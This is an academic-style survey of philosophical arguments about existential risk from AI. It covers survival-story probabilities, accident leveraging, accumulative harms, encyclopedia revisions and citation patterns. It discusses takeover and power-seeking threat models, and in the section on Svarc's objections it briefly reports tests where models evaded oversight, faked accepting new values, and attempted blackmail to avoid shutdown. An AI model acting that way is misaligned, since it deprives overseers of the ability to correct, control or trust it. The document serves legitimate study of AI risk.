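Cappelen and colleagues call AI systems "extremely powerful" if they could threaten humanity's survival, and they consider the next few thousand years. They count three outcomes as destruction: extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They do not count a world in which AI systems govern but leave people largely free in their personal lives.

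If humanity survives, at least one premise is false. The authors describe four "survival stories", two for each premise:

- Technical plateau. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment. Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight. Some of these systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

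A technical plateau requires lasting barriers to AI progress. Some critics of language models think that making them larger will never teach them to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such problems may matter for decades but probably not for millennia. Someone who asks only about this century could therefore reasonably give a technical plateau a much higher probability than they do. Cappelen and colleagues add that millions of human-level systems in control of weapons and much of the economy could be dangerous without being superintelligent.

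A ban would have to cover the whole world and last as long as the risk did. If it allowed existing systems but nothing stronger, the line between them would be fuzzy, and a clearer rule might have to forbid all machine learning. Each company or government also gets the rewards of its own research while everyone shares the risk, so each has a reason to carry on even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped. On this account, accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban. An accident would have to be large, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to prevent by adjusting that system. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but people still use cars despite more than a million road deaths a year.

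Alignment is less demanding than it may seem, because a system that cared only about abstract mathematics, or flew off to explore space, would leave people alone. But companies want AI workers that serve them against their rivals, which will bring those systems into conflict with some people. AI systems will also need scarce resources and may resist human control. If one did fly off into space, its makers would build another that stayed. The paper also expresses doubt that the main current method of alignment, in which people rate a model's answers, can prevent destruction in the long run.

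Oversight always depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up over time. Suppose the chance of a fatal failure is one in a thousand each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one such failure over 1,000 years is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To keep that chance to 5 per cent, the annual risk would have to be about one in 20,000.

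This reasoning assumes that the annual risk does not keep falling. If it began at 1 per cent and fell by a twentieth every year, the total risk would never exceed 20 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues expect the annual risk to fluctuate, because AI will sometimes gain abilities that existing safety methods cannot handle, and developers who have made a system safe will be tempted to make it more powerful. That is plausible while AI keeps improving, but it is less clear why AI should keep improving for thousands of years.

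### The calculation

The four stories work like layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. If each layer independently has a 50 per cent chance of holding, all four fail with a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. If each has only a 10 per cent chance of holding, the figure is 0.9⁴, or 65.6 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary forecasters. The middle columns give the chance, in per cent, that each layer holds if the earlier ones have failed:

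| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Moderate optimist | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 6.25 |
| Alignment fan | 10 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 21.6 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 47.9 |
| Pessimist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 65.6 |

The paper makes two slips. It gives the strong optimist a chance of survival 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival differ by a factor of about three. It also gives a range of roughly 24 to 81 per cent for the chance of destruction, for someone who thinks each layer has a 5 to 25 per cent chance of holding, but the lower figure should be about 32 per cent.

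The authors conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance must give alignment and oversight together at least 75 per cent to keep the risk below 5 per cent. They call this a strong attitude, but it is not very strong, since alignment and oversight would reach 75 per cent together if each had a 50 per cent chance of holding. The calculation does make it hard to dismiss the risk as one in a million, because a figure that low would require giving each of the four layers about a 97 per cent chance.

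The layers may also fail together. Rivalry between countries, for example, makes a ban less likely and gives developers a reason to hurry their work on alignment and oversight. Suppose there is an even chance that conditions are good, so that each layer holds with a probability of 80 per cent, or bad, so that each holds with a probability of 20 per cent. Each layer still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the probability that all four fail is

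0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.21,

more than three times the figure for independent layers. If they always held or failed together, it would be 50 per cent.

The method can handle this, because each estimate is supposed to be made on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. In the example, the right estimates are 50, 32, 24 and 21 per cent, since each failure is more evidence that conditions are bad. But it is easy to forget the assumption and write 50 per cent four times. Failures can also offset one another. If alignment proves difficult, the resulting accidents may make a ban more likely.

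### Whether the method presumes doom

"AI Survival Stories" was the target article of a symposium in the first volume of *Philosophy of AI*. Four commentaries and a reply completed the symposium in December 2025. Guido Löhr and Vincent Müller founded the journal because, according to Löhr, no existing journal was devoted exclusively to the subject. Cappelen, who co-wrote the target article, is on the journal's advisory board, and Löhr thanks one of the commentators, Leonard Dung, for advisory work, so the symposium is weak evidence of interest outside the field.

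Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes the method as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways people might be saved. She praises it for forcing optimists to say what they are relying on. Rory Svarc comes close to making the same point as a criticism. He suspects that the method assumes a "default path" to destruction that alignment techniques have to prevent.

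The calculation allows any figures, including optimistic ones, but it counts every future missing from the list as one in which humanity is destroyed. Dung gives the example of a world with many superhuman systems, some of them hostile to people and beyond human control, where humanity survives because each system would stop the others from taking over. He infers that the method gives an upper bound on the risk. Arguments like Carlsmith's leave out other routes to catastrophe, so they give a lower bound. Dung recommends using both, and if someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

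This check is useful if both estimates concern the same outcome over the same period, but Carlsmith's stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead. Neither figure is a true bound unless its inputs are accurate. Someone too cautious to give any single failure a very high probability will get too low a product, whether they multiply across the four layers or Carlsmith's six premises.

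Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept Dung's point in principle and are happy to add a fifth story about worlds with many AI systems, but they doubt that they have missed much else. They say that one can estimate whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, and that it would be odd if the friend stayed away for some other reason. This comparison makes their list look better than it is, because people know from experience why guests miss parties, while nobody has experience of surviving extremely powerful AI.

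The paper also offers a simple model of why many systems might be safer than one. Suppose that each superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of survival. If there are many, about half will be aligned, and if the systems bargain instead of fighting, people may end up with about half of all resources, which most would prefer to a coin toss for everything. The paper notes that the systems might fight, or that the aligned ones might be weaker. Developers may also train them all in much the same way, in which case they might all be aligned or all be misaligned, and having more of them would provide little protection.

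Dung had already published his own destruction argument, "The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment through AI" (*AI & Society*, 2024). He argues that by 2100 people will be able to build AI that can disempower humanity, and that competition will lead someone to build it. Since alignment is hard and many groups may build such systems, some will be misaligned. These will try to disempower humanity because doing so would help with a wide range of goals. As Cappelen and colleagues point out, denying any of these premises produces a survival story. The premise that misaligned systems will try to disempower humanity is the most open to challenge, because Thorstad and others say nobody has established this kind of claim about catastrophic power-seeking.

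### Conflict, destruction and changing values

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) grants that AI systems may come into conflict with people but denies that this gives much reason to expect them to destroy humanity. States have conflicting goals and plan for the long term, yet they do not inevitably wipe each other out. A father needs some power to look after his children, but more power is not always in his interest. Svarc argues that casting serious doubt on alignment would require showing that, for a wide range of plausible goals, a system would do best by pursuing power even if this destroyed humanity. He also objects to the evidence against current training methods. Half of the failures on one list cited by critics of these methods are older than the technique they are criticising.

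In reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they meant only to lower the estimated probability of alignment. States keep the peace partly through deterrence, and people may be unable to deter far more powerful machines. Cappelen and colleagues think a system would be more likely to turn on people who constantly replace it and frustrate its goals. They also cite recent tests in which leading models tried to escape oversight or pretended to have accepted new values, and one in which a model attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. These tests address the complaint about old examples but do not supply the step Svarc asked for, because a system may resist shutdown without having any reason to destroy humanity.

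In "Existentialist Risk and Value Misalignment", from the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies*, Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that a humanlike machine could change its deepest values, so a system that starts out aligned might not stay aligned. They call such changes existential choices and name the risk after the existentialists, who emphasised them. A career soldier who becomes a pacifist, for example, may spend the rest of his life opposing what he once served. This is a good argument against any guarantee that a system will stay aligned, but it does not show that the machine would be likely to choose worse values. A system might also excel at science and strategy without being able to change its deepest values, and so be powerful without posing this risk.

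### Accidents and safety work

Cappelen and colleagues argue that if accidents could lead to a ban on AI research, preventing them could make humanity less safe. They imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed, research continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. If the city had been lost, people might have banned the research in time. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, but they recommend preparing to use any accident to build support for a ban, which they call "accident leveraging".

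Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, think this strategy faces serious ethical and practical problems. They prefer to use the social unrest that may follow if AI rapidly replaces workers, and they hope this unrest could mobilise labour movements around the world. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they know of no good example of such unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that unrest in one country does little to change policy in another, and that the faster AI spreads through the economy, the harder it will be to remove.

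Vredenburgh's objection is moral. A regulator who interprets the safety rules loosely, thinking that only an accident will produce a ban, seems to be using the victims as a mere means to save others. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they support neither causing nor allowing accidents. But in the original paper they say that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer a system that holds companies liable after an accident to one that licenses products beforehand, partly because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. Someone who chose liability for that reason would be in much the same position as Vredenburgh's regulator.

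Cappelen and Hawthorne had raised a related worry with Josh Dever in "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?", also in the *Philosophical Studies* issue. They assume that AI systems will eventually fail, that a more powerful system will do more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before failing. It follows that some safety work makes things worse, just as a climber who is certain to fall would do better to fall near the ground. They present the argument partly as a puzzle, because its reasoning seems sound but its conclusion is hard to believe. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. The conclusion no longer follows if safety measures can prevent failure altogether, or make failures less harmful at any given level of power.

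### Harms that accumulate

All these arguments are mainly about systems powerful enough to destroy humanity. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses "decisive hypothesis" for the usual view that the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. She contrasts it with an "accumulative hypothesis" that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

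Her scenario resembles the fable of the frog that does not notice the water getting hotter. AI systems spread false information, help criminals attack computer networks, extend surveillance and put people out of work. None of these harms threatens humanity by itself, but they interact. For instance, people who no longer trust the news may not believe a government's warning about a cyberattack, and a government weakened by unemployment may be slow to repair the damage. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed spreads from one social system to the next. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, which no single bank causes and which is possible only because banks have been growing more fragile for years.

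This argument does not depend on the singularity hypothesis or the claim that AI systems seek power, so most objections to those claims do not affect it. It also gives people who study present harms and people who fear extinction a reason to work on some of the same problems. In a later article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) warns that letting one extreme scenario dominate the discussion narrows what people think AI safety should cover.

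Whether accumulated harms would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on definitions. Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that an existential catastrophe is a single decisive event, not a combination of events that is bad in sum. Kasirzadeh's gradual harms end in an unrecoverable collapse, so her scenario fits the usual definition of existential risk even if it does not fit Ord's remark. One could also call the event that triggers the collapse decisive, in which case she and Ord would disagree only about what made it so destructive. It is harder to explain why the collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from plagues, wars and depressions, and a world without power grids or governments would probably also have lost most of its AI, which might make recovery easier. The accumulative hypothesis makes a global catastrophe easier to imagine, but the claim that nobody could recover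 from it needs a separate argument.

Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction against the survival stories, arguing that a technical plateau would not save society if weak systems can wear it down. Cappelen and colleagues reply that any system that could cause extinction, even over hundreds of years, counts as extremely powerful, so a world with such a system would not have reached a technical plateau. This keeps their list consistent, but it means AI would have to stop improving at a much lower level to count as having reached a plateau. If Kasirzadeh is right about the harms AI already causes, it may already have passed that level.

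Vredenburgh also asks why the authors leave out a future in which competition with AI leaves people alive but very badly off. They answer that AI systems in control of humanity would probably have to intend this outcome, and that competition for resources would push people below subsistence and into extinction. This answer is inadequate, because gradual harm can occur without anyone intending it, and competition doesn't always eliminate the loser.

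Gradual harm is also difficult to regulate. The precautionary principle tells decision-makers to avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm, but each new AI system may add so little risk that no single decision triggers it. Vredenburgh suggests monitoring the resilience of whole systems, much as central banks run stress tests on banks. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a problem in practice, but say that in theory the principle would require a ban at some point, because the total risk must eventually cross the threshold and because each year's development makes the next year's more likely. People would still have to recognise the threshold when they reached it, and Vredenburgh thinks it is probably vague.

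People could also lose power to AI without any collapse. In "AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment" (*The Philosophical Quarterly*, 2024), Adam Bales argues that philosophers are often poorly placed to judge how likely a takeover is, since that depends on facts about future technology. He asks instead what it means for AI systems to gain power and for people to lose it, and what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. AI systems can gain power without people losing it. For example, a hospital that lets an AI system make its diagnoses gives the system a great deal of influence, but the doctors keep their power as long as they can overrule it. They lose much of that power if they forget how to make diagnoses themselves.

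## Encyclopedias, handbooks and citations, and which versions became standard

By 2026 philosophers had several careful versions of the argument that AI could lead to catastrophe, too many for one paper to discuss. A writer has to tell readers early on which one is meant, and the easiest way is to cite a version that referees will recognise. Short versions with numbered premises have an advantage because other people can copy them and name the premise they reject. Each new paper that cites a version makes it more familiar. Surveys and encyclopedia entries speed this up, since newcomers usually start with them and take their reading lists from them.

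If this account is right, we would expect later writers to repeat a survey's selection of arguments and sometimes to cite the survey instead of the original work. There is some evidence that they do both.

### Two editions of the encyclopedia entry

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy published the first edition of Müller's entry on 30 April 2020. His revision belongs to the Summer 2026 edition, according to the publications list of PAIR, the centre for philosophy and AI research that he directs in Germany. The sections on superintelligence compare like this:

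| | 2020 edition | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Last of ten debates | Eighth of ten debates |
| Heading | Singularity | Superintelligence & Existential Risk |
| Subheadings | Singularity and Superintelligence; Existential Risk from Superintelligence; Controlling Superintelligence? | Singularity & Superintelligence; Existential Risk |
| Length | About 1,900 words | About 1,750 words |
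| Works cited | 57 | 63 |
| Chalmers's argument | "A common version" | The version "now used more commonly" |
| Orthogonality thesis | Mentioned | Quoted from Bostrom |
| Instrumental convergence | Not named | Named and explained |

In a public draft of Müller's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry from October 2019, "Singularity" was a top-level section. He made it one of ten debates before publication, and it has stayed about the same size since, although he thinks people have probably written more on the ethics of AI and robotics since early 2020 than in all the years before. He kept 35 of the 57 works he had cited and added 28.

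The additions support his remark that mainstream philosophy journals now publish papers on AI. At least eight of the 28 come from general philosophy journals: six from *Philosophical Studies* and one each from *Analysis* and *Ratio*. But five of the six *Philosophical Studies* papers come from the journal's special issue on AI safety, which accounts for much of the change he noticed.

Between the 2020 and 2026 editions of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Müller's view of the debate changed more than his view of the argument. In 2020 he wrote that "despite some efforts" nobody had examined the assumptions behind the singularity in detail. He described the participants as technophiles, and thought the interesting philosophical question was whether the singularity was just a myth. In 2026 he dropped the complaint about unexamined assumptions and wrote that the subject had generated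 much discussion within philosophy. He had earlier cited Floridi for the suggestion that the singularity is a myth, but now listed him among those who "tried to stop the discussion". He ended both editions by saying that the risk is worth discussing even if it is very improbable.

The revision drops one good criticism. In 2020 Müller objected that Kurzweil and Bostrom seemed to treat intelligence as a single scale that ranks every agent, and that neither discussed intelligence at length. Nobody has since answered this objection in a way that would explain dropping it.

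He added the criticism that discussion of existential risk often goes with "fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a smaller benefit that is certain. A fanatic would prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a quadrillion future lives, which would save a million lives on average, to saving 100,000 people for sure. The criticism applies to people who think the risk from AI is minute and still want to give it priority, but not to Carlsmith, because someone can worry about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe within a lifetime without being a fanatic.

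Müller also writes in the 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that "the battle lines on the XRisk [existential risk] side now seem hardened". He sees more movement in the discussion of instrumental convergence and of AI risks in general. As evidence of the hardening, he cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky's 2014 handbook chapter, a 2022 work by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and a 2025 work by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. All these authors take the danger very seriously, and the chapter is six years older than the first edition of the entry. The citations might show that the most worried writers have not changed their minds, but they are not evidence about their critics. Some philosophers in the dispute have changed their positions slightly. Carlsmith raised his estimate of the risk, and Thorstad softened his criticism of the singularity hypothesis.

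An entry of this kind reflects its author's own part in the debate. Seven of the 63 works in the 2026 section are by Müller, alone or with others, and two more are by Leonard Dung, who has worked at his centre. Together these nine make up a seventh of the list. This is normal, but students who start with the entry see the field as one of its participants has organised it. In 2020 Müller wrote that he had to propose an order for the field because hardly any existed. In 2026 he found that his order had held up fairly well, which may be partly because people had been using his entry.

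### The Philosophy Compass surveys

*Philosophy Compass* published "Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk" in 2024. In it, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini review what they call "two influential arguments", the Problem of Power-Seeking and the singularity hypothesis. They take the singularity hypothesis mainly from Chalmers and Bostrom. For power-seeking they cite several sources, including Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith, and arrange the material around four questions:

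1. Why might AI systems seek power?
2. Why might they succeed?
3. Why could that be catastrophic?
4. Why would people build such systems anyway?

Their answer to the question about success is broader than Bostrom's. AI systems might be far more capable than people at tasks that bring power. They might also be very numerous, since software is easy to copy, and cooperate with each other. Or people might hand power over to them, for instance by letting AI control military drones.

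The four questions are easier to teach than Carlsmith's six premises, and a student can answer them without assigning any probabilities. But the answers don't provide an estimate of the risk. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini advise readers to treat both arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible rather than very probable.

The survey covers only dangers from AI systems pursuing goals of their own. It explicitly leaves out deliberate misuse and human error, and it says little about harms that build up gradually. A reader who took it as a complete list of AI dangers would miss the gradual kind that Kasirzadeh describes.

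D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini's companion survey of 2025 covers what people could do about the danger. It focuses on four areas where they thought philosophers could help most: giving AI systems ethical values, supervising systems more capable than their designers, working out what happens inside complex models, and making sure that systems accept correction and shutdown. A lecturer can use the two surveys to teach both the case for worrying and the main proposed remedies.

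Müller's revision already cites the earlier survey instead of an original source. When he introduces the term "instrumental convergence", he cites page 4 of the survey and Gallow's paper. He cites Bostrom's 2012 paper, which stated the thesis, shortly afterwards, but only for orthogonality.

Thorstad's June 2026 paper also relies on the survey. He counts power-seeking among the "two most central arguments" for existential risk and cites only the survey to support his claim that most people agree. But the survey's word, "influential", is weaker than "central", and three authors choosing two arguments for a short article cannot show wide agreement. One of the three, Bales, had also been Thorstad's colleague at the Global Priorities Institute.

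Thorstad had reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021 and criticised the singularity hypothesis in 2022, and the survey cites his work on both. He had probably already judged these two arguments to be central, and the survey gave him a source to cite for that judgement. Later authors can now cite both Thorstad and the survey for the same claim, although the evidence for it has hardly grown.

### How standard versions change

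People also alter a standard version as they repeat it. In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that certain subgoals are useful for a wide range of goals, and infers that agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad collects three later statements of the thesis, one from the *Compass* survey, one from Dung, and one from a chapter by Richard Ngo and Bales. All three keep the claim about usefulness and drop the one about what agents will do. Ngo and Bales also replace Bostrom's "wide range" of goals with "almost any final goal", a considerably stronger claim, and attribute it to Bostrom. A critic who refutes the stronger claim may not have refuted Bostrom's.

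Thorstad calls Carlsmith's six premises "a leading formulation" of the argument from power-seeking, and takes them from Carlsmith's shorter chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*. The version he prints refers to misaligned systems seeking power "in high-impact ways" and omits the trillion-dollar threshold from the 2021 report. Without that threshold, people who agree on what happened could still dispute whether the premise had come true.

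Thorstad himself makes another change, which he notes in a footnote. Carlsmith estimates each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, while Thorstad states the premises as separate claims. This makes no difference to his criticism, because he does not use the probabilities. It would matter to a reader who wanted to estimate the risk. Carlsmith gives disempowerment 40 per cent if the earlier premises are true, but the probability that all of them are true *and* disempowerment follows is only about 5 per cent. Suppose a reader took every premise to include the ones before it, worked out its probability correctly on that reading, and then multiplied the six figures:

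0.65 × 0.52 × 0.208 × 0.135 × 0.054 × 0.051 ≈ 0.00003.

The answer would be about 0.003 per cent instead of 5, because the reader would have counted the same doubts several times over.

### Handbooks and collections

In 2020 Müller wrote that the ethics of AI had "no authoritative overviews". In 2026 he listed seven handbooks and general surveys published between 2023 and 2025, as well as a survey of generative AI and a collection of debates, but he still thinks the field probably lacks "canonical works".

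*Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, is the best place to see what editors expect students to need. It has 29 chapters and is intended partly for university courses. It belongs to a Wiley series that also covers metaphysics, epistemology and the philosophy of mind, usually through pairs of essays on opposite sides of a question. Five chapters, about 74 of its roughly 450 pages, deal with alignment, control and the risks of advanced AI.

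The questions that organise those five chapters are whether people can solve the alignment problem, whether alignment would guarantee control, and whether AI ethics and AI safety are friends or foes. They do not include whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Only two of the five authors, Kasirzadeh and Müller, are philosophers. In the exchange on ethics and safety, the statistician Olle Häggström is much more worried about existential risk than Müller, but according to the editors they agree that people can take near-term and long-term risks seriously at the same time.

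The other chapters are mainly about what alignment and control would involve:

- Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, asks how ants would go about aligning humans with their interests. They could not give useful instructions, because they have no idea of most of what humans can do. He thinks people might be in the same position with a superintelligence, even if it were willing to obey.
- Kasirzadeh distinguishes three ways of framing the alignment problem, which she calls generic, mathematical and empirical. In each, one can aim for perfect alignment or for alignment that is good enough, which makes six different goals. She argues that researchers often talk past each other because they have different goals in mind.
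- Yampolskiy argues that nobody can control a superintelligence that keeps improving itself without giving up either safety or capability. The editors summarise his conclusion as being that any AI people can safely control "cannot exceed human capabilities". This can't be true of single abilities, since chess programs beat every human player and are easy to switch off. It has to mean general capability, and then it needs a much longer argument.

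A student could learn a good deal about alignment from these chapters without seeing the argument for catastrophe set out as premises and a conclusion. *Essays on Longtermism* is more useful for that, as it includes both Carlsmith's chapter and the one by Ngo and Bales. However, it is not mainly about AI, so most people looking for an introduction to the subject would not think of opening it.

Müller, A. R. Dewey, Dung and Löhr edited another volume dated 2026, *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence: The State of the Art*, for the long-running Synthese Library book series. PAIR also lists an Oxford handbook of the philosophy of AI that Müller is under contract to edit. He already writes the encyclopedia entry and edits the journal *Philosophy of AI*, so newcomers to the subject will find it hard to avoid his influence on what counts as standard. A reader of the collections on AI risk in 2016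 would have been in much the same position.

### What citations show

In a copy from November 2025, PhilArchive listed nine works that cited the 2024 *Compass* survey. Eight were philosophy papers and the other was a proposal for governing AI. Six of the nine belong to the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies*, which Kirk-Giannini co-edited while he was co-writing the survey or soon afterwards. He also wrote one of the other three. These works may have cited the survey because it was useful, but the list is not good evidence that philosophers outside this circle were reading it.

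The count of nine is certainly too low. The copy still describes as forthcoming several papers that had appeared by mid-2025, and it predates Müller's revision and Thorstad's June 2026 paper. The archive also mainly covers philosophy, so its list would miss most readers in other fields.

Counts that cover every field have the opposite problem. They include many more computer scientists than philosophers, so an argument could be prominent in them but almost unknown in philosophy departments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, mapped 3,550 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. They took the ethics papers from two computing conferences and many of the safety papers from the websites of laboratories and institutes. Their sources included both of the Oxford institutes where philosophers had worked on AI risk, but they acknowledge that the ethics half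 omits philosophy of AI published elsewhere.

Some citations are also mistakes. Thorstad lists "Turner and Schneider 2020" among the papers that build on Alexander Turner's theorem about power. His bibliography gives this as a handbook chapter by Cody Turner and Susan Schneider on whether people could merge with AI. The chapter came out a year before the theorem paper, but any database would still count the citation.

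A small comparison is more informative for the present purpose. The table shows which versions and criticisms appear in the two editions of Müller's section, in the *Compass* survey and in Thorstad's 2026 paper:

| Work | Müller 2020 | *Compass* 2024 | Müller 2026 | Thorstad 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bostrom 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
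| Müller and Cannon 2021 | Too early | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carlsmith 2021 or 2025 | Too early | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Compass* survey 2024 | Too early | – | Yes | Yes |
| Thorstad on the singularity | Too early | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four texts, two of them by Müller, are far too few to measure influence. Thorstad's paper is about power-seeking, so he had little reason to cite Chalmers. The most surprising gap is that Müller's 2026 encyclopedia section omits Carlsmith, whose argument Thorstad treats as a leading formulation.

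### Which version is standard for which purpose

The versions below run from the most securely established to the least:

1. **For the claims about goals, Bostrom's 2012 paper.** All four texts cite it. Müller quotes its orthogonality thesis and Thorstad quotes its instrumental convergence thesis, so even writers with different interests go back to its wording.
2. **For the general picture of a dangerous superintelligence, Bostrom's 2014 book.** All four texts cite this too, but mostly as background. Its argument is long and has no numbered premises, which makes it easier to mention than to test.
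3. **For the claim that superintelligence will come, Chalmers's 2010 paper.** It is the usual version in both reference works. Müller does not reproduce its premises or mention defeaters, however, so readers who want the actual argument still need the original.
4. **For a complete argument that ends in catastrophe, Carlsmith's six premises.** Specialists use them, both to defend the argument and to attack it. They are not yet standard in teaching, as the encyclopedia shows.
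5. **For a first overview, the *Compass* survey.** It is short, recent and fair to critics, and Müller and Thorstad both already rely on it. A newer survey could replace it quickly.

Müller and Cannon's paper is usually cited for doubts about combining orthogonality with superintelligence, and Thorstad's for doubts about rapid self-improvement. Müller now also gives a sentence each to the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues and to Kasirzadeh's distinction between abrupt and gradual catastrophe. No survey has yet been built around either idea.

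## How philosophers have judged the arguments since 2023

Citations show which arguments philosophers read, but not which ones they believe. The PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020 asked philosophers for their views on many questions, but neither asked about risk from AI. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget and Chalmers) reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, from free will to eating meat.

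The questions closest to AI risk on the 2020 list, which PhilPapers (2020) published before the survey began, are whether Searle's Chinese room understands anything, whether people would survive having their minds uploaded, and whether any present or future AI systems are conscious. The organisers considered asking whether human-level AI is possible, but left the question out. Chalmers knew about the subject, but he and Bourget drew many of the new questions from other philosophers' suggestions, so the omission is some evidence that philosophers did not yet consider AI risk a central question.

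In a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, half the respondents gave a probability of at least 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions presupposed the existential-risk perspective. Dreyfus had refused Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire for a similar reason, and a poll of philosophers would probably have the same problem.

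### What a signature means

The closest thing to a public vote is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". At least 20 of them listed a current or former post in philosophy. Chalmers, Dennett, Peter Singer, Peter Railton, Hilary Greaves, Huw Price and Andy Clark signed. So did many philosophers who had written about the risk or soon would, including Carlsmith, Goldstein, Kasirzadeh, Kirk-Giannini, Levinstein, Ord, Sharadin and Wallace.

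People who sign the sentence accept that the risk is large enough to deserve serious public effort, but they do not commit themselves to a probability, a date or any particular argument. Wallace had estimated the risk at only about 2 per cent when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. Sharadin rejects the usual defence of instrumental convergence, and Kasirzadeh thinks the danger could build up gradually. Signatories also need not think AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, because the sentence lists both without ranking them. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed, later said he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not of the word "extinction".

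In 2015 Dennett compared the singularity to an urban legend, so his signature may reflect a change of mind. But he was already worried then about people's dependence on machines, and he could have signed for that reason without expecting a superintelligence.

The list is poor evidence of what most philosophers think, because people who disagreed had nothing to sign. CAIS confirmed the names by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, but at least three of the philosophers, Goldstein, Kirk-Giannini and Sharadin, held CAIS fellowships at the time. The list does show that several of the best-known living philosophers were willing to express concern in public, whereas most of the famous philosophers who responded to *Superintelligence* had dismissed it.

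### Kirk-Giannini's stocktaking

In 2024 Kirk-Giannini gave a talk called "What Remains of the Traditional AI X-Risk Argument?" at MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*, a one-day meeting at the Australian National University. In his abstract he grants that recent work by philosophers challenges the foundational assumptions of the Problem of Power-Seeking, but he concludes that there is "still cause for serious concern". He knew the criticisms well because he was co-editing the journal issue that contained several of them.

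The abstract gives the verdict without the reasons, but the two halves of the verdict are compatible. Refuting an argument removes one reason to believe its conclusion and leaves any others in place. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent probability to catastrophe through power-seeking and an independent 2 per cent to catastrophe by all other routes combined, for a total of about 12 per cent. If critics persuade them to cut the first figure to 2 per cent, the total is still about 4 per cent.

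How much that matters depends on how low the probability is. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, Wallace's 2 per cent means 160 million expected deaths, which would justify a large effort if the effort had a reasonable chance of working. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million means 1,600 expected deaths, fewer than die on the world's roads in a day. Someone who accepts Thorstad's figure and still wants to make AI risk a global priority has to also count the people who would otherwise live in the future.

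An essay from the research centre global dis:connect quotes Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. This requires the expected number of future lives to be about 10⁴⁰. With a number that large, almost any probability above zero outweighs everything people could do for those now alive. *A Sleight of Hand (2024)*, a commentary in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, objects that this kind of calculation lets abstract and uncertain benefits outweigh concrete harms to living people.

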